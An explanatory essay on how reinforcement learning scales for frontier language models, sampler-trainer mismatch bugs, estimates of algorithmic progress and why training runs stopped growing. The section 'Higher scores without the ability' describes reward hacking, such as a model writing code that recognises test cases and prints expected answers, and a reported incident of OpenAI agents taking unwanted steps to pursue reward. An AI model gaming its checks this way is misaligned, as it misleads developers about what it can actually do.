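In a common form of RL, the model attempts the same problem several times, say 16, and a program marks each attempt right (1) or wrong (0). The training program subtracts the group's average from each mark, then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With a success rate of 1%, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of groups (0.99^16).

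The information in a right-or-wrong mark depends on the success rate p:

bits per attempt = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

The maximum is one bit, at a success rate of 50%. Longer attempts spread that bit over more tokens.

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
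| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A pretraining run with a loss of 1.8 gets up to 2.6 bits of information from each token. RL uses a similar amount of compute per token. For a model with N parameters, it needs about 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it, while pretraining needs 6N. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates that for tasks at the frontier, RL offers something like a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, and that the gap will widen as tasks get longer.

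This comparison counts bits but doesn't measure how useful they are. The grade at the end of a task concerns exactly the ability the developer wants, so a bit of reward could easily be as useful as thousands of bits of ordinary web text. The table is a better guide to how costs grow within RL. If the success rate stays the same, a task with 100 times as many tokens costs 100 times as much per bit.

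### Curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public study of how RL scales, using more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate, the share of attempts it got right, on 1,000 problems they had set aside. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve as compute C increased:

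R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Their best recipe had a B of about 2, so the model makes 80% of its total gain by twice Cmid, 94% by four times and 99% by ten times. Another tenfold increase in compute would add less than 1% of the total gain. Pretraining has no such plateau under the Chinchilla law.

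A developer should therefore care most about what raises the ceiling.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| A different loss function (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Higher ceiling |
| Computing the output layer in 32 bits | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
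| Generating attempts continuously while training | Faster, with a similar ceiling |
| How the program averages and normalises scores | Mostly speed |
| More attempts at fewer problems, with the same total | Almost none |

The division is less clear-cut in practice than in the table. When Khatri and colleagues took their finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. When one good choice is undone, the others seem to compensate for it.

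The early part of a run predicted the rest well. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the 8-billion-parameter run matched its progress up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. Three repetitions of the recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another. These forecasts are useful, but they cover only a two- or threefold increase in compute, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss over a 10,000-fold increase. The 8-billion-parameter run was also small by industry standards. At 10% utilisation, 100,000 GB200-hours come to about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP pretraining run.

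Later work shows that the forecasts are less reliable outside mathematics. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. When they extended training to almost twice the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were good for mathematics tests but much less reliable for coding and planning. A developer in the middle of a run may therefore be unable to tell whether the ceiling is close. Cheng and colleagues also mention that Meta reported straight-line gains in training scores for Muse Spark. Those gains don't rule out a ceiling, because the middle of an S-curve looks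 straight.

One explanation for a ceiling on RL gains is that RL mostly makes a model choose its existing good strategies more often. Cheng and colleagues found that the average number of distinct strategies per question, across 240 questions, fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. The trained model often solved more problems than the original on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries. One exception was a planning task that the original model rarely solved, where first-try success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from 16 samples of the original model's answers, though that is too few samples to show that the strategy was new.

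If RL works largely with what pretraining supplies, a better base model should raise the ceiling on what RL can achieve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that a lower pretraining loss strongly predicted a higher score after RL, and that the relationship became more consistent with more RL compute. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of that model's RL compute. So when an RL run stops paying off, a better base model may help more than additional training steps.

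The longest successful forecasts come from games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results for runs with up to 100 times the compute in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Elo scores, which rate players by their results against one another, were much more predictable than the average reward. This suggests that some of the unpredictability comes from the choice of score, though nobody has shown that the finding carries over to language models.

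### Ord's analysis of OpenAI's charts

The most influential argument that RL scales badly rests on charts OpenAI published for o1 and o3. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) compares two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with roughly 100 times as much inference compute, which lets the model think for longer before it answers, but only from about 33% to 66% with roughly 100 times as much RL compute.

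That is 30 points per tenfold increase for inference and 16 or 17 for RL. At the RL rate, going from 20% to 80% takes nearly four tenfold increases, or about 10,000 times the compute. A later chart that included o3 showed a similar slope, with scores rising from 26% to 88% as compute grew 10,000-fold.

So far, these increases have added little to the total compute used for training because RL started so small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord concluded that developers could not afford to continue for long, and that most further gains would have to come from longer and more expensive thinking each time someone used a model.

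He also estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. This estimate is much less reliable because it combines a rough exchange rate between pretraining and inference with the one between inference and RL, and an error in either changes the result enormously.

Critics mainly dispute what Ord counts as a gain from RL, rather than the slopes. In his account, RL's main benefit was to let models make good use of much longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. He attributes most of that gain to inference because the developer pays for the longer reasoning with every answer. But without RL, the model couldn't have used the extra tokens well, so some of the gain is due to RL. A developer deciding whether an RL run paid off should count the whole gain and subtract the higher cost of serving the model.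 The run could still pay off if the model can now do longer jobs that customers value more. Ord doubts that they would pay enough. Someone who spends about a dollar a day on AI would have to spend $1,000 a day to cover a thousandfold increase in inference, unless the price per token fell.

Ord's wider claim that compute is losing its power assumes that pretraining has stalled too. The main evidence is GPT-4.5, but people disagree about which version of GPT-4 to compare it with. It looks impressive beside the original from March 2023 but not beside the improved versions that followed. Ord replies that those versions improved through post-training, so if GPT-4.5 had the same post-training, its extra pretraining added little. Outsiders don't know how much post-training GPT-4.5 had.

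The charts are weak evidence. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, xAI's chart had none either, and AIME is a single test. The 10,000-fold rule also seems hard to reconcile with Khatri and colleagues' results. On their curve, with a B of 2, a model goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with just four times the compute, then levels off. Their runs used a fixed recipe and a fixed set of problems, while OpenAI probably changed both between o1 and o3. If so, Ord's slope describes a series of S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last, and the compute needed for further gains depends on how quickly researchers find the next one.

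### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

RL has its own silent bug, a mismatch between the program that generates attempts quickly (the sampler) and the one that calculates the updates (the trainer). Both load the same parameters, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they give the same token slightly different probabilities because they add numbers in different orders, with different code and sometimes different precision. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny difference in a router's score can send a token to a different expert.

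According to Dwarkesh Podcast's notes, this drift is no problem for a model that only answers users. It matters in RL because the update assumes that the trainer's version of the model produced the attempts. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the trainer gives it 0.01. The token then appears in the training data 40 times as often as it should. The usual correction multiplies the token's contribution by a weight:

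weight = trainer's probability ÷ sampler's probability = 0.01 ÷ 0.4 = 0.025

This corrects the choice of that token but not the choice of the text before it, which the sampler also chose. The weight for a whole attempt is the product of the weights for all its tokens. If the trainer's probabilities are 0.1% higher at each of 10,000 tokens, the product is about 22,000. If differences of that size are randomly positive or negative, the product is typically within about 10% of 1. A biased mismatch is therefore much more dangerous on long tasks.

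The figures of 0.4 and 0.01 come from a real run. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes how a multimodal model's training collapsed when a few tokens in an attempt, sometimes only one, had gaps that large. The average gap for the other tokens was around 0.001. As more attempts contained such tokens, the gradients surged and the model's choices became increasingly random. Some remedies only delayed the collapse by a few steps, but strictly filtering the affected data out of training worked. The evidence is partly correlational, but the filter's success suggests that the bad tokens were a cause of the collapse and not just a symptom.

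Khatri and colleagues measured a less visible case of the same fault. They raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the output layer in 32 bits in both programs, which reduced the mismatch there. Without the fix, the run would have looked normal and levelled off at 0.52, and no amount of extra compute would have taken it to 0.61. That makes the fault worse than the pretraining flaws discussed earlier, which a developer can make up for with more chips. The harm depends on the recipe, though. Removing the fix from the finished recipe hardly affected the 8-billion-parameter model, but it did hurt Scout, a mixture-of-experts model.

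Precision may not fully explain the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch changes during training instead of staying constant, and recommends a different learning-rate schedule to fix it. Engineers can check for this bug directly. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) has the trainer recalculate the probability of every token the sampler chose, then takes the difference between the trainer's and sampler's log probabilities. For the token above, the difference is −3.7, when it should be zero. This makes a silent bug easy to measure, provided that engineers check the worst tokens as well as the average.

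### Higher scores without the ability

An RL run can also fail through reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Suppose one attempt in 16 uses a trick that always works, while honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. The average score is 0.34, so relative to that average the trick scores +0.66 every time and an honest attempt scores −0.04 on average. Training will push the model towards the trick, and the score will climb smoothly, so a developer who watched only the score would think the run was going very well.

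There was a possible case in 2026, when OpenAI agents that were pursuing a reward took steps the company hadn't wanted. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, suspects that the key to the incident is that OpenAI was still training the model at the time. In this kind of RL, he points out, the developer sets a goal and lets the model take whatever steps achieve it. His reading is plausible, but it is partly a guess from OpenAI's wording, and it doesn't tell us how much of the run's reward came from unwanted behaviour or how much compute was lost. (A developer may also pause RL for safety reasons, as OpenAI did that summer, which costs time even if the training is working.)

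Scores can also become a poor measure of ability without any cheating. In some of Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, the pass rate on set-aside problems similar to the training problems kept rising while results on other tests stagnated. Larger batches avoided this. Throughout training, developers therefore need to run tests that the reward doesn't depend on.

### Why longer tasks have not slowed progress

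Progress has stayed fast and may even have sped up, which is puzzling given these problems. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, asked what the pessimists had missed. Tasks have become longer, so each FLOP should bring less reward signal, and developers can't keep multiplying RL compute as they did from GPT-4 to o1 and o3.

Part of the answer is that RL still had a lot of room to grow. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. From that starting point, a developer could increase RL compute 27-fold, to match pretraining, without quite doubling total training compute. Ord's argument allows for this, but it applies only once RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute, and developers other than xAI have published little about how close they are to that point.

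Better base models probably matter more. The information argument assumes that the success rate stays fixed or falls as tasks get longer. But a stronger model succeeds more often from the start, so fewer groups of attempts fail entirely. By the formula above, raising the success rate on a long task from 1% to 50% yields 12 times as many bits per attempt, enough to offset a twelvefold increase in length. Scout's sixfold saving over the smaller model shows that the effect can be large, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that it comes from better pretraining in general, not just from model size.

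Training recipes have improved too. Continuous generation reduced the time chips spent waiting, and better loss functions raised the score at which runs level off. Longer attempts slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, which bears on Patel's question because it shows that they can be worth the extra compute. Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, thinks bug fixes may account for much of the gain, and the 32-bit output layer is one documented example. Developers could also reward progress partway through a task, so that a million-token attempt with 20 checkpoints would give up to 20 bits instead of one. Khatri and colleagues leave such rewards to future work, and it isn't publicly known how much the leading laboratories rely on them.

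These improvements explain why the slowdown didn't come, but they aren't a reason to expect progress to accelerate. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* argues that steady trends in AI have always consisted of many hard-won advances that felt like breakthroughs to the people involved, and that progress would have slowed without them. On that view, better RL recipes were needed to keep progress on trend. Once RL compute can no longer grow cheaply, developers will depend more on better recipes, better base models and larger total budgets.

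## How much capability different developers get from the same compute

If recipes matter this much, two developers with equal compute should often end up with models of unequal capability. Outsiders can't rerun a company's training to check, but they can compare released models. Statisticians fit a formula, called a regression, that predicts a model's test score from its training compute and release date, then measure how far each developer's models score above or below the prediction. A developer whose models consistently score above it gets more capability from each FLOP than its competitors do.

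### What compute and date leave unexplained

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this method to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and fitted this formula:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + date effect + developer effect + remainder

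Here y is the share of correct answers and C is compute in FLOP. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the left side, which would raise a model's share of correct answers from 50% to 69%. Any other effect can be converted into a compute multiplier by dividing it by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result. DeepSeek's effect of 0.28, for example, gives 2.3, so DeepSeek performed as well as a typical small developer would with 2.3 times the compute. Microsoft's multiplier was about 60.

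The estimates for the companies with the most expensive runs are too uncertain to rank them. The estimates are 13 for xAI, 10 for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic, but moving xAI's effect by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 1.5 to 118.

Among models from ten major developers, after allowing for who made each model and when, one at the 90th percentile still used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Because scores rise slowly with compute, that gap is equivalent to the difference between scoring 35% and 65%. Fine-tuning, specialisation or a wrong compute figure could account for much of it. Most bugs would be undetectable in data this scattered, since even a flaw that wastes 27% of the compute changes efficiency by a factor of only about 1.4.

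Comparisons between developers can depend heavily on the compute estimates used, as GPT-4.5 shows. Mertens and colleagues find that it compares less well with OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B does with Meta's. The difference is 1.3 in the units of the formula, or a factor of 44 in compute. But they put GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10^27 FLOP, a figure from LifeArchitect.AI, a website of estimates. That is about 20 times the 2 × 10^26 that seems likely from the model's chips and training time. Using the lower figure, with the rest of the formula unchanged, reduces the factor to about 2. When the team left out all models with figures from LifeArchitect.AI, compute still explained most of the progress at the frontier.

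### How fast recipes improve

The date effect measures software progress, the fall in the compute needed for a given result as algorithms and data improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach the same loss falls to about a third of its previous level each year.

A newer estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. They then assume:

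capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series. Their average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Other reasonable methods gave very different estimates.

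| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| k from three Llama families | 6× (range 1× to 50×) |
| k from the Llama 3.1 family alone | 20× |
| k from all models together | About 3× |
| One regression on compute and date | 20× |
| Direct comparison of similarly capable models | 2× to 400×, median about 10× |

Anson Ho, who worked on both papers, wrote in an Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026 that his best guess was 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He also acknowledged that one of his papers had assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, which he called clearly false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains that this matters because developers choose how much compute to use partly by how good their recipe is, which outsiders can't observe. If teams with promising trials launch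 bigger runs, compute and recipe quality rise together, and a regression can't separate their effects. Ho concedes that growth might be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated.

These figures allow a rough check on GPT-4.5. Using ten times GPT-4's compute should have added 0.39 to GPT-4's capability score, and nearly two years of better software another 0.57, for a total of 2.56. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, which is what the formula would predict for a sixteenth of its compute. Much of the shortfall is probably due to its lack of reasoning training, since every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

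### Old inventions, repairs and better data

Experiments suggest that much of this progress did not come from a stream of new algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) undid the improvements in a small modern transformer. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 at that scale. But the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute, from about 8 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one.

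Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and the smaller changes by 2.6, which includes a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts. The total is about 3,360, compared with the 22,000 that the 2024 paper estimated for 2012 to 2023. This total is uncertain because it is extrapolated a long way from these experiments, in which the largest model had only 29 million parameters.

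An invention whose value grows with compute makes software progress hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. While T is smaller than A, doubling T quadruples capability. An analyst who assumed that capability equals A × T would conclude that the algorithms had become twice as good, even though they had not changed.

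Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the usual figures for algorithmic progress include several things besides invention. He thinks improvements to the core learning method, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. The Chinchilla correction fixed a mistake, which developers can do only once. Fixing bugs also raises measured progress, so a field that starts with many flawed runs will appear to progress rapidly as it corrects them.

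Byrnes also suspects double counting. Suppose a developer adds chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. The company may record this as a compute multiplier of 1.5. An outsider who sees more chips at the same utilisation and multiplies the growth in compute by 1.5 would count the gain twice.

As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, roughly 600 times less than the approximately $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning methods, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to better data. Excluding hardware, the cost fell by a factor of 100 in seven years, or 1.9 a year. He chose the four factors to fit the total, so the breakdown is only a possible explanation. He also says he has never trained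 a language model.

Others give data an even larger role. In *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that compute doesn't explain. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested the idea in *pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025. Their results favour data, though they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. If data matters this much, a developer can fall behind because its data is worse, even if its code has no bugs.

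### How one wasteful model inflates progress

In December 2025, Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, he fitted a line through the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The median across the scores was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and his weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Epoch AI lists his overall guess as 20-fold per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

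A line of this kind depends heavily on its first point. Suppose better recipes cut the compute needed to reach a given score tenfold each year, but the first developer to reach that score uses five times as much compute as an efficient developer needed at the time. If an efficient developer matches the score t years later, the measured annual improvement is a factor of 10 × 5^(1/t).

| Time until an efficient developer matches the score | Measured yearly fall in compute |
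|---|---|
| 2 years | 22× |
| 1 year | 50× |
| 6 months | 250× |
| 1 month | 2.4 billion× |

The last row is close to a real case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could compound this into progress of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year. The same problem appeared earlier in image recognition. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, or by a factor of about 3 a year, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months, or by a factor of about 250,000 a year.

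One critic objected that Scher's result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had supposedly used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient recipes. When Scher repeated the calculation without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew the claim. The objection is stronger for Grok 4, which Scher had left out of his main analysis because its compute was too uncertain. Adding Grok 4 and other models with uncertain compute raises the median from 16 to 70.

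Wasteful models therefore explain some of the most extreme figures but not the typical figure. Other objections from the critic still stand. Developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use.

Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower can train on the leader's outputs. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. This 33-fold saving required the larger model to exist first. A 16-fold yearly saving is plausible for followers who want to match an existing score, but the leader's next run will probably benefit less.

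### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. Outside estimates put each at roughly 4 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is near the top of the range for GPT-4.5. A week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached a similar score on the Artificial Analysis index with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Grok 4 scored 2.51 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, level with OpenAI's o3 and slightly below GPT-5. With their k of 0.168, OpenAI's GPT-5 recipe would have needed only about an eleventh of Grok 4's compute to match it.

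The simplest explanation is that xAI, founded in 2023, had less time to refine its data and methods and compensated by using more chips. A silent bug would look the same from outside, but there is no public evidence of one.

How xAI divided its compute may also matter. If it used as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as on pretraining, as its chart suggested, some of that RL compute may have been used after the gains had levelled off. OpenAI reached GPT-5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model than GPT-4.5, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

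The gap may also be smaller, because the figure for GPT-5 leaves out any compute used to train models it learned from. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If OpenAI did the same for GPT-5, counting GPT-4.5's roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP as well as GPT-5's 10^26 would shrink the fivefold gap to less than twofold.

Grok's own compute is also uncertain. Low utilisation can make estimates based on the number of chips and the length of a run too high, though it doesn't make a model worse for a given number of operations. An estimate that assumed 40% utilisation when the true figure was 11%, the average later reported for xAI's whole fleet, would be 3.6 times too high.

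Grok 4 was close to the best available model when it came out, so it was not a failed run in the ordinary sense. xAI probably used more compute than its rivals to get a similar result, but it could have been less than twice as much or more than ten times as much.

### Failures that never enter the data

Post-training and the choice of benchmark distort all these comparisons. When Mertens and colleagues lack separate figures for fine-tuning, they count only the compute of the base model, so good post-training looks like efficient pretraining. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the 41-fold spread between models grows to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers trained specifically for mathematics. Ho and colleagues found that, compared with what their overall capability predicted, Claude models did better on a programming test and worse on one that uses images, so how efficient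 a developer looks can depend on the test.

The most serious gap in the data for studying failed runs is the absence of the worst failures. Ho and colleagues concentrated on highly cited models, and outsiders cannot test a model that its developer never released, such as Claude 3.5 Opus. Suppose five runs use equal compute, but their results match those of flawless runs using 100%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10% of that compute. If developers release only the best three, the average in the data is 80%, although the true average is 56%. The best run also appears 1.7 times as efficient as the worst, when it is actually 10 times as efficient.

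This bias is probably stronger for large runs, because an expensive model has to beat cheaper ones to be worth releasing, as Gemini 3.5 Pro had to beat Flash. If developers released all their small models but only the best three in five of their large ones, the large models in the data would average 80% and the small ones 56%. A tenfold increase in compute would then look like a 14-fold increase, so the regression would overstate what a developer can expect from its next large run.

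## What held back the growth of training runs

A failed run can slow scaling directly, by occupying chips for months, or indirectly, by making its developer less willing to pay for a bigger run. Runs can also stop growing for reasons unrelated to failure, such as a shortage of chips or a better use for them.

### The largest runs since GPT-4

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The last column below shows the compute each model would have needed to match that rate, starting from GPT-4. All figures are outside estimates, in units of 10^26 FLOP.

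| Model | Released | Estimated compute | Compute at fivefold growth from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.2 | – |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4–5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.1–5, probably about 2 | 4.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 1 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | no reliable estimate | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | no reliable estimate | 28 |
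| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | no reliable estimate | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | no reliable estimate | 54 |

In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Developers have probably done larger runs since without disclosing them, but outsiders can't be sure. In November, Epoch AI (2026) still gave the growth rate as fivefold, but one slow year would barely change a trend fitted to six years of data.

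Up to mid-2025, the largest training runs stayed fairly close to the trend, but the best models fell below it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its compute. GPT-5 is the most striking case. It probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 and only about a tenth of what the trend implied, whereas every earlier GPT model had probably used more than its predecessor, by roughly a factor of 100 per whole version number. GPT-4 was unusually large for its time, so extrapolating from it sets a demanding standard, but even at fourfold growth GPT-5 would have had less than a fifth of the expected compute.

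Some published compute figures can't be used to study failed training runs. When developers of language models disclosed too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimated compute from benchmark scores. A model whose training went wrong scores badly, so this method would underestimate its compute and hide the waste.

### SemiAnalysis on OpenAI's pretraining

In November 2025, SemiAnalysis made the boldest public claim about failed runs in an article about Google's chips. It said that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. SemiAnalysis presented this as a sign of how hard such runs are but gave no source.

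The claim would be true if OpenAI's runs kept failing, which is how many readers understood it. It would also be true if the runs worked but OpenAI found the models too expensive to offer widely, or if the company used its chips for something else and launched no such runs. OpenAI finished GPT-4.5, a full-scale run by any reasonable standard, and sold access to it. That run would contradict the claim without the word "broadly", which excludes GPT-4.5 only because it was so expensive and OpenAI withdrew it from developers within months.

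SemiAnalysis had described the same model more favorably a year earlier. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, SemiAnalysis hinted in a December 2024 article that OpenAI was using Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, to generate training data for smaller models and to judge their output. If so, the run had some value even without broad deployment.

GPT-5.5 weakened the claim further. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, April 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, called it "materially better at some tasks than all other models". If OpenAI built GPT-5.5 on a new full-scale pretraining run, the drought ended after just under two years. Some observers suspect instead that it may be GPT-4.5's base model with much more RL. In that case GPT-4.5's pretraining run was sound, and the model was disappointing in 2025 because OpenAI hadn't yet done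 the right post-training. Neither possibility suggests that OpenAI had lost the ability to train large models.

Failed runs could still have mattered without outsiders noticing. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute other than the final training runs of released models. An abandoned run costing $200 million would be only about 4% of that. The total could include several such runs, but it is not evidence that there were any.

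GPT-4.5 probably influenced OpenAI's next decision. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet, which he calls "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. That disappointment would have given OpenAI good reason to try something other than an even larger pretraining run, even if nothing had gone wrong in the run itself.

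### Too few chips for 10^27 FLOP

GPT-5 would have needed roughly 10^27 FLOP or more to continue the old pattern. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. He thought the run would in practice have occupied about half the company's chips for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible".

Three months may even be optimistic. If all the chips were H100s running at 40% utilisation:

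10^27 ÷ (250,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 10 million seconds, or about 116 days

The run would need 51% utilisation to finish in 90 days. Transformer also cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving users. That would have left 280,000 chips for all research, and this run would have taken nearly 90% of them for almost four months.

The shortage eased quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The same 250,000 chips would have been 65% of its capacity at the end of 2024 and 14% at the end of 2025.

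This growth also gives a rough idea of how fast runs could have grown if chips had been the only limit. If the fleet grew fourfold a year and each flagship run used the same share of it for the same length of time, a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would arrive after 3.3 years, in mid-2026. A run in August 2025 would have used about 28 times GPT-4's compute, or nearly 6 × 10^26 FLOP. A lack of chips therefore explains why GPT-5 wasn't a 10^27 FLOP model, but not why OpenAI stopped at about 10^26 when it had already trained GPT-4.5 with more compute and fewer chips.

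xAI is another problem for an explanation based only on chip counts. At the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of 615,000 H100s, the fewest of the five American developers that Epoch AI compares, against 1.2 million at Anthropic and 1.6 million at Google DeepMind. Yet it had trained the largest known model. What a developer does with its chips can matter more than how many it has.

The location of chips also matters, because a developer with plenty in total may still have to wait for a suitable site or learn to train across several. When Transformer published its article in late 2025, xAI's Colossus was thought to be the only single site large enough for a 10^27 FLOP run, and a new run of that size wasn't expected before 2027. Other companies would have had to connect several data centres, which is less efficient. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection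 of Epoch AI's posts, includes a forecast that no data centre will have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

The world's supply of AI compute did not limit training runs in 2025. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI, and the five big developers together probably used less than half. That could change fairly soon, because the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. If installed capacity grew at that rate and all five developers quadrupled their compute every year, as OpenAI did, they would go from using half the world's supply to using all of it in about a year and a half.

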